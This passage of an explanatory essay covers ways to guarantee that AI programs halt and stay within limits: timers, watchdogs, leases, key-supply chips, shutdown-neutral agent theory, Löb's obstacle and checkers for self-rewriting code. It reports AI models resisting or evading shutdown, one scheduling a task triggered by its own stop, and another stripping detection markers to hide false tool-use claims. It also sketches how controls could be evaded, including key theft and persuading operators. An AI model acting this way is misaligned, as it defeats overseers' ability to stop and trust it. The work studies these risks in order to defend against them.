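An ordinary neural network is guaranteed to halt because each layer performs a fixed computation. For the same reason, one pass through the network takes a nearly fixed number of operations. A layer that turns 1,000 numbers into 2,000 typically has two million weights and performs two million multiplications. A language model makes one pass for each token (a short piece of text) it writes. If it uses all its weights in every pass, it performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 140 billion operations per token.

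The resources needed for one pass are only nearly fixed because the model also compares each new token with earlier ones, which takes more time and memory as the text grows. Most models have a maximum text length, which also limits the resources one pass can use.

An agent calls a model repeatedly and uses tools between calls, often until the model's output indicates the task is finished. No quantity in the model's output is guaranteed to decrease with every call, so the designer has to supply a ranking function, such as the number of calls remaining. With a limit of 100 calls and 2,000 new tokens per call, the model writes at most 200,000 tokens. Writing that many takes the model with 70 billion weights about 2.8 × 10¹⁶ operations, plus the work of reading its input.

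An AI agent can use more resources reading text than writing it. In *Harnessing LLMs as Agents*, Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2026) analyse how an agent's resource use depends on its harness, the software that decides what to send to the model and when. Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step produces 500 tokens, and each depends only on the step before. The model reads about 2.5 million tokens if the harness sends the whole history every time, but only about 50,000 if it sends just the latest result.

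These results concern how many calls and how much reading a task requires. They don't limit how much a particular agent will use, so the designer still has to set a budget. A tight budget can make the agent less reliable. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments with GPT-6 Astra, combining many steps of a mathematics problem into a single call greatly reduced the input, but the model answered correctly less often.

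A limit on calls to the model also leaves out the tools. A single tool call can start a program that runs for hours, so the designer needs to meter the tools or set a time limit for each call.

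## Can a program be guaranteed to stop when told to?

An operator can stop the example job only if the stop signal arrives and the machine then halts the job. If the job is a capable autonomous system, it also matters whether the job has any reason to interfere. It is easiest to prove that the machine will halt the job, because the proof can cover every program, including one that ignores the signal.

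### Making the machine stop

Most processors have a timer that sends an interrupt at regular intervals. When an interrupt arrives, the processor suspends the running program and jumps to an operating system routine called the handler. Even if the program's own code never checks for a stop signal, the handler can check for one and, if there is one, never return to the program.

Suppose the timer fires every 10 ms, the processor can put off an interrupt for at most 2 ms, and the handler needs at most 1 ms to remove the job. In the worst case the signal arrives just after a check, so the job halts 13 ms later, well within its limit of 100 ms. To establish this bound, someone has to prove that:

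- no software disables interrupts for longer than 2 ms;
- the job cannot alter the handler, the timer, or the table that tells the processor where the handler is;
- nothing restarts the job afterwards;
- the stop covers every copy of the job.

Ordinary programs cannot disable interrupts, because the processor reserves that power for the kernel. The kernel briefly disables them while it changes data that a handler might also need. The 2 ms bound is therefore a claim about the kernel's worst-case timing, and it depends on the kind of analysis researchers carried out for seL4.

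It is easy to overlook that a halted program may start again. Many cloud services treat a halt as a fault and restart the program, and the program may also have scheduled a task for later. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a program that starts a task when an AI agent stops sending it a regular signal, so stopping the agent triggers the task. The paper recommends that evaluators keep records of everything an agent starts or schedules, stored where the agent cannot modify them. Copies of the program may also be running on other processor cores or on a graphics processor in the same machine, and this machine's handler cannot stop copies on other machines.

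The timer interrupt doesn't help if a bug leaves the kernel stuck with interrupts disabled. Engineers handle this case with a watchdog, a separate counter that runs down to zero and then resets the processor. Working software keeps setting the counter back to its starting value, so it reaches zero if the software freezes. Watchdogs are common in devices that are hard to reach, such as spacecraft.

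An ordinary watchdog restarts the machine, but a reliable shutdown requires one that cuts the power or holds the processor in reset until a person intervenes. Only the monitor, not the job, must be able to set the counter back, and only after checking that no stop signal has arrived. With a 50 ms counter, the machine then loses power at most 50 ms after the monitor last set it back, whatever the software is doing. Proving this involves only a counter and a power switch, which are much simpler than a processor.

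### Getting the signal to the machine

No protocol can guarantee that a message gets through a network that may lose messages. Suppose a job halts only when it receives a stop signal. Even if the operator sends the signal a thousand times, the network may lose every copy. The job then receives the same input as if the operator had sent nothing, so it keeps running.

Repeating the signal helps against random faults. If each copy independently has a 1 in 10 chance of being lost, the chance of losing all ten copies is 1 in ten billion. But repetition doesn't help if the cable is cut. Acknowledgements don't solve the problem either, because an operator who hears nothing cannot tell whether the network lost the signal or the reply.

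A lease is a permission to run that expires unless the operator renews it. The job therefore stops by default, and the operator ends it by not renewing the lease. Lost messages can only make the job stop sooner.

Suppose leases last 60 seconds, the machine's clock may be wrong by up to 1 second, and halting takes at most 100 ms. After the last renewal, the job halts within

60 s + 1 s + 0.1 s = 61.1 s.

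For this to hold, the lease must run from the moment the operator issues it. If the machine counted from when a renewal arrived, a renewal delayed ten minutes in the network would give the job ten extra minutes. The operator can write the expiry time into a signed renewal, but then the operator's clock and the machine's clock must agree. Alternatively, the machine can send a request containing a new random number, which the operator signs in the reply, and count 60 seconds from when it sent the request. The operator can only reply after that, so the lease never ends late if the machine's clock runs at the right speed. An ordinary quartz clock drifts by only a few milliseconds in a minute, so a 1-second allowance is more than enough unless someone tampers with the clock.

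In the formula for the shutdown limit, stop(s) now becomes true when the operator stops renewing the lease, and k rises from 100 ms to 61.1 s. The limit is still a safety property, and the job can no longer avoid it by blocking incoming messages. The operator can also send an ordinary stop signal, which will usually work much sooner, and rely on the lease if the signal fails.

Short leases cause needless stops. If the operator renews a 60-second lease every 15 seconds, the job stops when the network loses three renewals in a row. If each renewal has an independent 1 in 100 chance of being lost, this happens about twice a year on each machine. A 120-second lease lasts through six losses in a row, so chance losses would almost never stop the job, but the job could then run for 121.1 seconds after renewals stop.

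### Token supplies and expiry dates

The physicist Anthony Aguirre proposed building this default into AI chips in *Crypto-fed Computation* (2022). A chip would need a steady supply of cryptographic keys to keep computing. Without them it would stop, or slow to a small fraction of its normal speed so that its programs could continue without disruption. Whoever supplied the keys could also see how much computation each chip was doing. Aguirre sketched three versions, while noting that this was not his field and that better ones probably exist:

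- **A wallet.** The chip pays for computation with tokens from a cryptocurrency wallet, which the operator refills. Aguirre was unsure whether the chip could reliably detect a faked payment confirmation.
- **Signed permissions.** The chip asks a controller for permission to perform a number of further operations, and the controller signs its reply. The software that handles this on the chip must be secure against tampering.
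- **Stored hashes.** The manufacturer chooses secret random numbers and stores only a hash of each one in the chip. When the operator reveals a number, the chip computes its hash, finds the match, unlocks a fixed amount of computation and erases that entry. The chip can therefore perform only a fixed amount of computation in its lifetime.

Aguirre pointed out that a chip could request more keys than it needs and save the rest. Saved keys could delay shutdown because keys limit the number of operations, not the running time. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second and has saved keys for 10¹⁷ could run for 100 seconds at full speed after the supply ends, or for nearly three hours at 1% of full speed.

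Tegmark and Omohundro credit Aguirre with the idea and add tokens that expire soon after they are issued, which makes each token a lease. They compare the result to bacteria that are bred to need a rare chemical and so die if they escape the laboratory. In their scheme, a regulator could issue tokens to an approved project, which would pass them to its machines. Either the regulator or the project could then stop the machines by withholding tokens.

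Tegmark and Omohundro also propose "mortal AI", a program with an expiry date after which their provably compliant hardware will not run it. The hardware needs its own clock, but it doesn't need a network or an issuer because the date can't be renewed. The expiry date can't help in an emergency before that date, and the hardware must reject copies that someone has given a later one.

### What it costs to stop by default

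If the server that issues renewals fails for longer than a lease lasts, every machine that depends on it stops. An operator can add backup servers, but if any one of three servers can renew a lease, a thief who steals one server's key can keep a job running. Requiring signatures from two of the three is a reasonable compromise, because the machines can then keep running when one server fails, and a thief would need to steal two keys.

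Leases also give power to whoever issues them. A government or company that controlled the tokens for most AI chips could shut down its rivals, or keep a system running that everyone else wanted to stop. Aguirre claims that, with his off switch, a runaway system could not continue without taking over the source of the keys, which makes that source an obvious target. Tegmark and Omohundro note a related problem with hardware that disables itself when someone tampers with it. An attacker cannot take over the hardware, but can disable it by tampering with it on purpose.

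Some systems are dangerous to stop. If its control program halts, a drone in flight falls and a chemical plant may overheat. For such systems, the operator can define "halted" to mean that the job has lost control of the equipment, and have a simpler program land the drone or cool the plant. That program needs its own proof and must keep running after the lease ends. If no simple program can do this, the operator has to choose between the danger of stopping and the danger of continuing.

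Most operators would probably let a server renew leases automatically. The job would then run until a person intervenes, as it would without a lease. The lease still protects against a broken connection to the machine, but not against an operator who fails to notice a problem or hesitates to act.

### Systems with a reason to interfere

A program's goals can matter even though the proofs about timers, watchdogs and leases cover every program. The proofs all rest on a machine model, and Omohundro warned that a system with a reason to break its constraints would exploit any errors in that model. He gave an example from cryptography in which two virtual machines on the same computer were supposed to be separate, but one extracted a decryption key from the other using traces that the other had left in the processor's instruction cache.

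A system with a reason to stay on might similarly try to steal the key that signs renewals. It could also persuade the operator to keep renewing, and no proof about the machine rules that out. In the tests in *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026), current AI models usually obeyed requests to stop, but none did so in every scenario, and some carried on even after verifying that a request was genuine.

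Researchers have therefore looked for a mathematical description of an agent that has no reason to interfere with its own shutdown. Soares and colleagues set out the problem in 2015. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026), they wanted systems that tolerate or assist attempts to turn them off, do not manipulate or deceive their programmers, tend to repair broken safety measures, and preserve people's ability to correct them as they evolve. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) similarly count a system as shut down only if its subagents have shut down too.

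The theorems of Soares and colleagues assume that the agent maximizes expected utility. If it expects a score of 10 when it keeps running and 0 when someone presses its shutdown button, it gains by preventing the press. If the scores are the other way round, it gains by causing one. Stuart Armstrong, one of the 2015 paper's authors, proposed adding a correction θ to the agent's score after a press:

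θ = E[U | not pressed] − E[U | pressed].

Here U is the original score and E its expected value. In the example θ is 10, so the agent expects 10 either way and gains nothing from influencing the button, or even from keeping it in working order. If repairing a broken button would lower its score by 0.1, the agent leaves it broken. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, thinks the approach shows some promise, but reports that Soares and colleagues found several ways such agents fail to be reliably shutdownable.

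### Learning from interruptions

In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong studied agents that learn by trial and error while people sometimes interrupt them. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) describes this as work on agents that do not resist when people modify their actions. Suppose a warehouse robot gets more reward for fetching boxes from outside than for sorting them inside, but people switch it off and carry it in whenever it rains. The robot may learn to stay inside, because interrupted trips bring less reward.

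Whether this happens depends on the learning rule. In Q-learning, a standard method, the agent estimates the value Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. After receiving a reward r and reaching situation s′, it moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where the maximum is over all the actions a′ available in s′, and γ is a discount on future rewards. Because the formula uses the best next action and not the one the agent actually takes, a forced action does not lower the estimate. A similar method called Sarsa uses the action actually taken, so interruptions do affect what the agent learns. Orseau and Armstrong showed that Q-learning has the property they wanted, which they called safe interruptibility, and that a small change gives it to Sarsa.

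The result for Q-learning assumes that there are finitely many situations and that the agent keeps trying every action in each of them forever. It holds only in the limit of endless learning. The main objection is that the interruptions are temporary and the agent continues to learn after each one, so the theorem does not show that an agent would accept a permanent shutdown.

### Thornley's theorems

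Thornley proved three theorems that apply to agents that maximize expected utility and to some that don't. In his terms, an agent "prefers" one outcome to another if it acts as though it does. Suppose an agent's shutdown button has a 50% chance of being pressed if the agent leaves it alone, 10% if the agent tries to prevent a press, and 90% if it tries to cause one.

The first theorem states that an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent a press, and that an agent that prefers a press will try to cause one. It assumes that:

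- the agent's preference between two options does not depend on what other options there are;
- its preferences are transitive, so if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it prefers X to Z;
- it thinks at least one step ahead;
- it prefers a higher chance of the outcome it prefers;
- it does not mind shifting probability between outcomes to which it is indifferent;
- it does not care whether it has tampered with the button, apart from the results.

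In the example, preventing a press of the off switch raises the agent's chance of staying on from 50% to 90%, so an agent that prefers to stay on will prevent it.

An agent could avoid this conclusion by having no preference about the button. The second theorem shows why that is difficult for a useful agent. It keeps the first two assumptions and adds completeness, which means that for any two outcomes the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Suppose the agent's task is to discover facts, and it is indifferent between a short run and a long run that each yield three facts. It prefers a long run with four facts to a long run with three, so it must also prefer the long run with four to the short run with three. If each run can yield zero to five facts, there are 36 pairs of a short and a long run, and the agent has a preference in at least 30 of them.

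The third theorem concerns agents that accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Suppose an agent prefers 5 facts today and 10 tomorrow to 6 on each day, and prefers 6 on each day to 6 today followed by shutdown. By transitivity, it prefers 5 today and 10 tomorrow to 6 today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to avoid shutdown tomorrow. More patient agents will give up more. For this theorem, Thornley assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, that its preference between two options does not depend on which others are available, and that it cares only about how well it achieves its goals at each step and when shutdown occurs.

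Designers must therefore make an agent violate at least one of these conditions to be sure that it will leave the button alone. They could train it to dislike tampering with the button, but Thornley doubts anyone could be confident that this dislike was strong and general enough.

Thorstad's main objection is that nobody in Thornley's model has asked the agent to shut down. A request gives the agent new information, because people who urgently want it to stop may know of a danger it has missed. An agent that cares about human preferences would also distinguish between tampering with a button and tampering with it after being told to stop. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something it has found but drops it when asked. Thornley's theorems therefore do not show that agents are likely to resist a clear request in an emergency, unless one also assumes that they care little about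 what people want. But the objection gives an operator no guarantee of compliance, because it depends on the agent believing the warning and caring about the people who give it.

### Agents that are neutral about shutdown

Thornley's solution is to give up completeness. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025), he proposes training agents to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers five facts to four when both runs are short or both are long, but has no preference between any short run and any long one. This is a gap in its preferences rather than indifference, so adding a fact to the long run does not make the agent prefer the long run.

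Thornley proves that this pattern, together with other conditions, makes an agent act as if it cannot affect its chance of shutdown at each moment. Such an agent would have no reason to spend effort changing that chance. In 2026, Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way in simple grid worlds where the agents collect coins. Thorstad reports that the agents scored close to the maximum, both for choosing evenly between run lengths and for collecting coins given the length of the run.

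Thorstad objects that this makes agents less useful. In one of his grid worlds, the game lasts two steps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An agent trained to choose evenly between the short and long games leaves the button unpressed in half its games, even if the long game offers a thousand times as many coins. Thornley's proof does not require an even choice, and the agent can treat some run lengths as much more likely than others. But an agent that treats shutdown as beyond its control may neglect useful precautions. For example, if a flat battery counts as shutdown, a robot may have no reason to recharge.

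*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) instead proposes giving shutdown commands strict priority over every other task, so that no amount of progress on another task can outweigh disobeying a command. The argument assumes that the system can understand what people want when they give the command. Strict priority could also make the system sacrifice all its useful work to reduce a tiny risk of missing a command.

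All these results describe an ideal agent. To use one of the results in a guarantee, someone would have to prove that a particular program has the preferences the theorem assumes. Training a neural network towards those preferences does not prove that it has them.

### Making shutdown the goal

In *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2025), Goldstein and Robinson proposed giving an AI the goal of being shut down. The designers could reward it with access to the shutdown button for completing tasks, and arrange for dangerous capabilities to let it reach the button too. But in Thornley's model, an agent that prefers shutdown tries to cause it, which it could do by frightening people into pressing the button.

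*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) develops the idea with two nested sandboxes, which are restricted environments for running a program. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that an AI with any worrying capability could break out of it. A button just outside the inner one shuts the AI down. For example, the designers could publish a website that triggers shutdown as soon as the AI visits it. An AI that gained unrestricted access to the web would use it to switch itself off. A weaker AI would do its assigned work as a second-best goal.

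Conitzer gives an informal theorem that people who follow this plan never create a dangerous AI. For every dangerous set of capabilities, he assumes that there is a lower set for which the following hold:

- an AI with at least the lower capabilities can break out of the inner sandbox;
- people test an AI between the two levels before they build anything more powerful;
- that AI immediately breaks out and presses the button;
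- people then stop building more powerful AI.

The proof is that before anyone could build a dangerous AI, a less capable one would have shut itself down and people would have stopped.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong. Designers may fail to anticipate a dangerous capability, or capabilities may jump past the level being tested. The AI might delay its shutdown, create other AI systems to make sure it gets shut down, or do great damage in the process. If it runs safely for years, people may come to depend on it and then lose it suddenly. People may also keep going when the plan requires them to stop. A company whose AI keeps shutting itself down has a commercial reason to strengthen the inner sandbox and try again. Each time it does, the AI needs greater capabilities to reach the button.

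## Can a program that rewrites itself be kept within its limits?

A program can stay within its limits through any number of rewrites if an outside checker approves a proof that each new version does so before that version runs. This does not control how capable the program becomes. Omohundro asked only that self-improvement leave the other constraints in place. Suppose the example job searches a sorted list of ten million numbers by looking at each in turn, which takes up to ten million comparisons. It then rewrites itself to look at the middle number and discard half the list each time, which takes at most 24 comparisons. Both versions can meet all four limits.

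To cap capability itself, a designer would need a formula for it, and researchers have not agreed on one. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) represents a program's true quality by a score that may be impossible to compute. Limits on memory and instructions restrict capability only indirectly, and nobody knows how much a clever program could do with 10⁹ instructions.

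### Forbidding changes to the code

The strictest rule is that the code never changes:

for every i: code(sᵢ) = code(s₀).

Operating systems can enforce much of this. The processor records which regions of memory a program may write to and which it may execute. If no region is ever both writable and executable, a program cannot write new machine instructions and then run them. The system can also require a valid signature on any code it loads from disk. Programs that rewrite their own instructions need an exception. Tigress, for example, is a tool that disguises C programs by making them self-modifying. According to *Self Modify* in its manual, users need to make the program's code region writable and may have problems on newer versions of Apple's operating system.

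These protections cover only machine instructions. An interpreter is a fixed program that carries out the instructions in a script, so changing the script changes the behaviour without altering the interpreter. Similarly, an AI agent may run on fixed code but read a file of its own notes at the start of each session. If it writes "skip the slow check next time" in the file, it has changed its future behaviour. Moser and colleagues therefore count new prompts, weights and rules for using tools as self-updates, along with changes to the code.

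A program that rewrites its own script, notes or weights stays within its limits if the proof treats all three as arbitrary input, as the proof of an instruction meter does. Some proofs rely on particular weights, for example to show that a network never requests more than a certain amount of memory. The operator then has to freeze the weights too or demand a new proof when they change.

### Checking each successor

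A more permissive rule lets the program replace its code, but only with a successor that comes with a proof. Call the original program P₀ and its successors P₁, P₂ and so on. The checker accepts a successor only with a proof that, from the moment it takes over:

- it keeps to the hardware, resource and shutdown limits for as long as it runs;
- it cannot alter the checker, or install new code without the checker's approval.

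The limits then survive any number of rewrites, by induction:

1. People check the proof for P₀ before they start it.
2. Suppose the version now running, Pₖ, has an accepted proof. Then Pₖ can install Pₖ₊₁ only through the checker, so Pₖ₊₁ has an accepted proof too.
3. Every version that ever runs therefore has an accepted proof. Any violation would have to occur at some particular step, while some particular version was running, and the proof for that version rules it out.

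No proof has to describe what later successors will be like. P₁ could be a simple program and P₅₀ one that no person understands.

The last step of the induction works because all four limits are safety properties. It would fail for a property like "the task eventually gets finished". Each version could come with a guarantee that it or a successor will finish the task, then hand over to the next version before finishing it, and these handovers could go on forever.

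An operator also has to allow for the time checking takes. If the job has used 900 million instructions when it submits a successor, and keeps working during the check, the count will be higher when the successor takes over. The proof can cover every count up to 950 million, and the host can confirm at the handover that the actual count is within that limit. The check must not delay a stop signal. It should also have its own budget, since a job could otherwise keep the machine busy by submitting endless worthless proofs.

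Researchers have proved facts about code that changes while it runs. Most verification methods assume that a program's instructions stay fixed in memory. In *Certified self-modifying code*, Shao, Cai and Vaynberg (2007) dropped this assumption and treated instructions as data that a program can read and write. In *Verified Just-In-Time Compiler on x86*, Myreen verified a compiler that generates machine code while the program runs. One version generates all the code at once, and the other generates each piece when it is needed. The machine model includes the instruction cache, where the processor keeps copies of recent instructions. Without it, a proof might describe the new instructions in memory while the processor was still running old copies.

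Myreen's compiler follows a fixed procedure, so one proof about the procedure covers all the code it will produce. A program that invents new algorithms needs a new proof for each one, which is much harder to automate.

The checker can also be simpler than a proof checker. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes a gate that adopts only changes that bring a verified gain and pass adversarial testing. The improving program cannot edit the gate's criteria, and people can undo any adopted change in one step. The gate is small enough that its designers could check its rules on all 72 inputs that can reach it. In one trial, a small model's accuracy on unseen questions rose from 20% to 70% under this gate. The exhaustive check covers how the gate responds to test results, but not whether those results predict how the new model will behave elsewhere.

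### Löb's obstacle

The most permissive rule would let the program replace the checker as well. This might be useful because a checker with stronger axioms could accept successors that the present one has to reject. In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. They found that the simplest design is limited by a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

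Suppose agent A takes an action only after proving that the action is safe. Its proofs use T, a consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic. A is considering whether to build B, which will follow the same rule and also use T. A cannot predict B's actions, since B may be cleverer. But A knows that B will take an action b only after finding a proof in T that b is safe. Write □φ for "T has a proof of φ". To conclude that B will be safe, A needs to prove in T, for every action b,

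□(b is safe) → b is safe.

Löb's theorem states that if T proves □φ → φ, then T proves φ. So if A could prove the formula for b = "disable the off switch", T would prove that disabling the off switch is safe. If A could prove it for every action, T would prove every action safe, and its safety proofs would be worthless.

The derivation uses three facts about □:

- if T proves φ, then T proves □φ;
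- T proves that if □(φ → χ) and □φ, then □χ;
- T proves that if □φ, then □□φ.

It also uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "if T proves this sentence, then φ". In symbols, T proves that ψ is equivalent to □ψ → φ. Suppose T also proves □φ → φ.

1. T proves that □ψ implies □(□ψ → φ), because ψ and □ψ → φ are equivalent.
2. T proves that □ψ implies □□ψ. Together with line 1, this means that □ψ implies □φ.
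3. Since T also proves □φ → φ, it proves □ψ → φ.
4. But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ, and therefore T proves □ψ.
5. From lines 3 and 4, T proves φ.

The fixed outside checker avoids this obstacle because no program in the chain has to prove that the checker's logic is reliable. Pₖ only needs a proof about its own behavior, that it will not install unchecked code. People still have to infer that Pₖ₊₁ obeys the limits from the fact that the checker accepted a proof about it. They make this inference outside T, when they decide to trust the checker.

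The drawback is that the logic stays the same until people change it, and the checker rejects any successor whose safety can be proved only from stronger axioms. The program could still be allowed to install a faster checker for the same logic if it proved that, for every successor the new checker accepts, there is a proof the old checker would accept. That claim compares two programs and does not require T to prove its own soundness, so Löb's theorem does not rule it out.

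### Partial remedies

An agent can get around the obstacle by using stronger axioms than its successor. Let T₁ be T₀ plus the axiom that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₂ can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. But the axioms get weaker with each successor, so a chain that starts at T₁₀₀ can include only a hundred successors.

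Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also gave two ways to construct an endless chain of agents. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) reports that each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a set level of reasoning power. Weaver notes that a machine cannot affirm that its own present reasoning is sound, let alone its successor's. He suggests that a solution might restrict which parts of its source code the machine may rewrite. A checker that the machine cannot rewrite is one such restriction.

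Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar implemented a form of self-trust in software in *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (2015). HOL is a logic for writing machine-checked proofs. Their software can infer φ from "HOL proves φ" by assuming that a very large infinite set exists, which HOL itself cannot prove. With this assumption, one can build a model of HOL inside HOL and show that whatever HOL proves is true in the model. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the system with the assumption is stronger than the system whose proofs it accepts. They used an infinite hierarchy of such assumptions to extend the method to systems that replace themselves.

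Other researchers have changed the logic. Many standard models of knowledge and belief lead to a contradiction once agents can reason about their own reasoning. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics that avoid this contradiction. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) instead proposes that a program trust its successor only approximately and for a limited period.

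Stuart Armstrong noted in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities do not face the obstacle. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility keep their properties over time. But an agent that approves a successor because it expects a high score has not proved that the successor will stay within 64 MiB.

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) goes further and questions whether agents should rely on proofs. It argues that recent AI has come from statistical learning, and that a proof about the outside world is no more reliable than a statistical calculation because it depends on assumed probabilities. This objection works well against an agent that tries to prove that all its actions will turn out well. It is weaker against Omohundro's limits, most of which concern what a program does on a described machine.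 The book accepts that proofs in pure mathematics do not depend on observations.

In *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), Russell, Dewey and Tegmark listed verifying systems that modify themselves many times as a research problem. They wrote that it was not yet clear whether or how anyone could overcome the logical difficulty. The remedies found so far either rely on assumptions from outside the system or give up strict proof.

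### Gödel machines

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, the best-known design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself. One part of the program solves problems while a second part searches for a proof that some rewrite would raise the program's expected utility. When it finds a proof, the program makes that rewrite. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) describes Schmidhuber's original algorithm, in which the second part lists theorems until it reaches one that recommends a rewrite. Nobody had built a Gödel machine by then.

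Because the searcher is part of the program, a Gödel machine may also rewrite the searcher. The machine cannot justify a new searcher by arguing that everything the searcher proves will be true, because that would need the kind of self-trust that Löb's theorem rules out. It would also preserve the four limits only if its utility function rewarded keeping them. A designer could fix this second problem by requiring a proof that the new version keeps to the limits, as well as a proof that it scores higher.

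It is hard to prove that a rewrite improves a program. Moser and colleagues use a simple score in which a program gets 1 if it eventually outputs 1 on a certain input, and 0 otherwise. Proving that a new program is better than the old one then means proving that the new one outputs 1 and that the old one never will. The old one may run forever, and no set of axioms can prove this in every case where it is true. So any gate that requires proof of improvement blocks infinitely many real improvements.

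The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) replaces these proofs with tests. It is a coding agent that proposes changes to its own code, tries each new version on programming problems, and keeps an archive of versions to build on. Its developers reported that its success rate on a benchmark of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. They also described a failure in which one version got a high score by removing markers they had added to the agent's output to detect when it falsely claimed to have used a tool.

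Testing is the usual approach. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) surveyed 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% measure improvement against something a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. In almost all of them, the procedure that makes the improvements does not itself change.

A program can lose abilities over a long series of updates that each pass testing, even if it never cheats. Moser and colleagues construct a series of programs that are tested on an even number of tasks under a time limit. With ten tasks, the first program can solve all ten, but too slowly for any to count. Each update lets the program solve one more task in time but makes it unable to solve another. After five updates, the measured score has risen from 0 to 5, while the number of tasks the program can solve at all has fallen from 10 to 5. An occasional test with a longer time limit would reveal the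 loss.

If tests also decide whether a change is safe, small errors add up. A check that wrongly accepts 1% of unsafe changes has less than a 1% chance of stopping all of 500 independent unsafe proposals. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) sets two conditions for a check that has to work indefinitely. The rates at which it accepts unsafe changes must have a finite sum, as 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on do, and the rates at which it accepts good changes must have an infinite sum. A proof checker meets the first condition if its trusted base is correct, because it never accepts an unsafe change. It can keep accepting improvements only if the program keeps finding proofs that they are safe.

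For Omohundro's purpose, it makes sense to prove that the rewritten program stays within the four limits and to test whether it is an improvement. If a test is wrong, the program becomes less useful but stays within its limits.

### Does self-modification make lasting guarantees impossible?

Gumbau Mezquita argues in his 2026 preprint that an AI cannot be both general and certified to remain safe as it changes. He models self-modification as a rule that turns any program into its next version. His main theorem is that, for a safety property P, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the program and its next version will both satisfy P or both violate it. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "the next rewrite preserves P".

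One of the theorem's assumptions is that Φ turns at least one program that has P into one that lacks it. A rewriting rule with a sound checker never does this, because it keeps the old version unless the new one has an accepted proof. So the theorem does not apply to the chain P₀, P₁, P₂ described above. The theorem also covers only properties that depend on a program's inputs and outputs. This excludes memory limits, because two programs with the same outputs can use very different amounts of memory.

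A system can be certified permanently even if its behaviour never stops changing, although Gumbau Mezquita concludes from the theorem that this is impossible. The theorem rules out a general method, but some cases are still easy to settle. Suppose P is "gives an answer to every input", and Φ depends on a program's answers to the inputs 0 and 1. If both answers are the same number, the next version answers every input with that number plus one. Otherwise, the next version never answers anything. This rule meets all the theorem's conditions. For example, it turns the program that returns its own input, which has P, into one that does not. But a program that always answers 0 becomes one that always answers 1, then 2, then 3. Its behaviour never stops changing, and a one-line induction proves that every version has P.

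Another of his theorems concerns verifiers that observe a program's behaviour on only finitely many inputs at each stage. A program can behave well on exactly those inputs and badly on all others, and do so again after every rewrite. This is a strong argument against certifying a system that rewrites itself by tests alone. A proof checker avoids this weakness because a proof about the code can cover all inputs.

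He also argues that supervising AI systems with other AI systems leads to an endless regress, because a supervisor able to audit a general AI must itself be a general AI that needs auditing. A proof checker doesn't need to understand the system it supervises, so it can consist of a few hundred lines of fixed code.

Gumbau Mezquita discusses proof-carrying code and accepts that his theorem need not apply if designers restrict Φ to a small set of permitted changes. He objects that the program has to pause for each check, and that the check has no general guarantee of correctness. The delay is a real drawback, and if a new version starts before its check is finished, unapproved code runs in the meantime. But a sound checker does guarantee that each successor it accepts is safe. It may fail to accept some safe successors, so the program may get stuck with its current version even though better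 ones exist.

### When a company trains the successor

A rule about one program's code does not cover companies training new models with help from existing ones, which was the main way AI systems improved in 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and called it "our first model that was instrumental in creating itself", according to Future AGI's *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. Early versions of the model had helped debug its training run. The blog post *When AI Builds Itself: Recursive Self-Improvement and the Problem of Drift* (2026) reports that later that year, Anthropic used internal figures to argue that AI was already speeding up AI development.

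Suppose a model confined to machines A and B finds a better training method, and its developers use it to train a new model on machine C. The old model's code and weights have not changed, so a monitor that watches code(s) would not intervene. The new model is a separate program with its own machines and budget, and the limits apply to it only if the developers impose them again. Omohundro's staged plan also depends on people, who would have to insist on a proof for S₂ before switching it on, no matter how much S₁ had helped design it.

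## Do the limits hold for other computations that the program starts?

The four limits can cover every process that the example job starts on machines A and B. Researchers have proved much of what this requires for one small kernel. On any other machine, the limits hold only if that machine enforces them too. If the job's output leads a person or another AI system to start a computation, researchers have no accepted model in which to even state the guarantee.

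### Budgets that come out of the parent's

The group formulas limit the total memory and instructions of the job and all its descendants. The simplest way to enforce a total is inheritance, in which a new process takes its budget from its parent's. Suppose the job has 10⁹ instructions left and starts three child processes with 2 × 10⁸ each. The kernel subtracts 6 × 10⁸ from the job's balance, which leaves 4 × 10⁸, so the four balances still add up to 10⁹.

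To prove this for any number of descendants, the instruction meter's invariant has to cover the whole group. Let f(p) be the balance of process p and n(p) the number of instructions it has executed. The kernel has to preserve

f(p) ≥ 0 for every p, and Σ n(p) + Σ f(p) ≤ 10⁹,

where the sums include processes that have finished. The argument for a single meter still covers each instruction that a process executes, so only two other kinds of event need checking:

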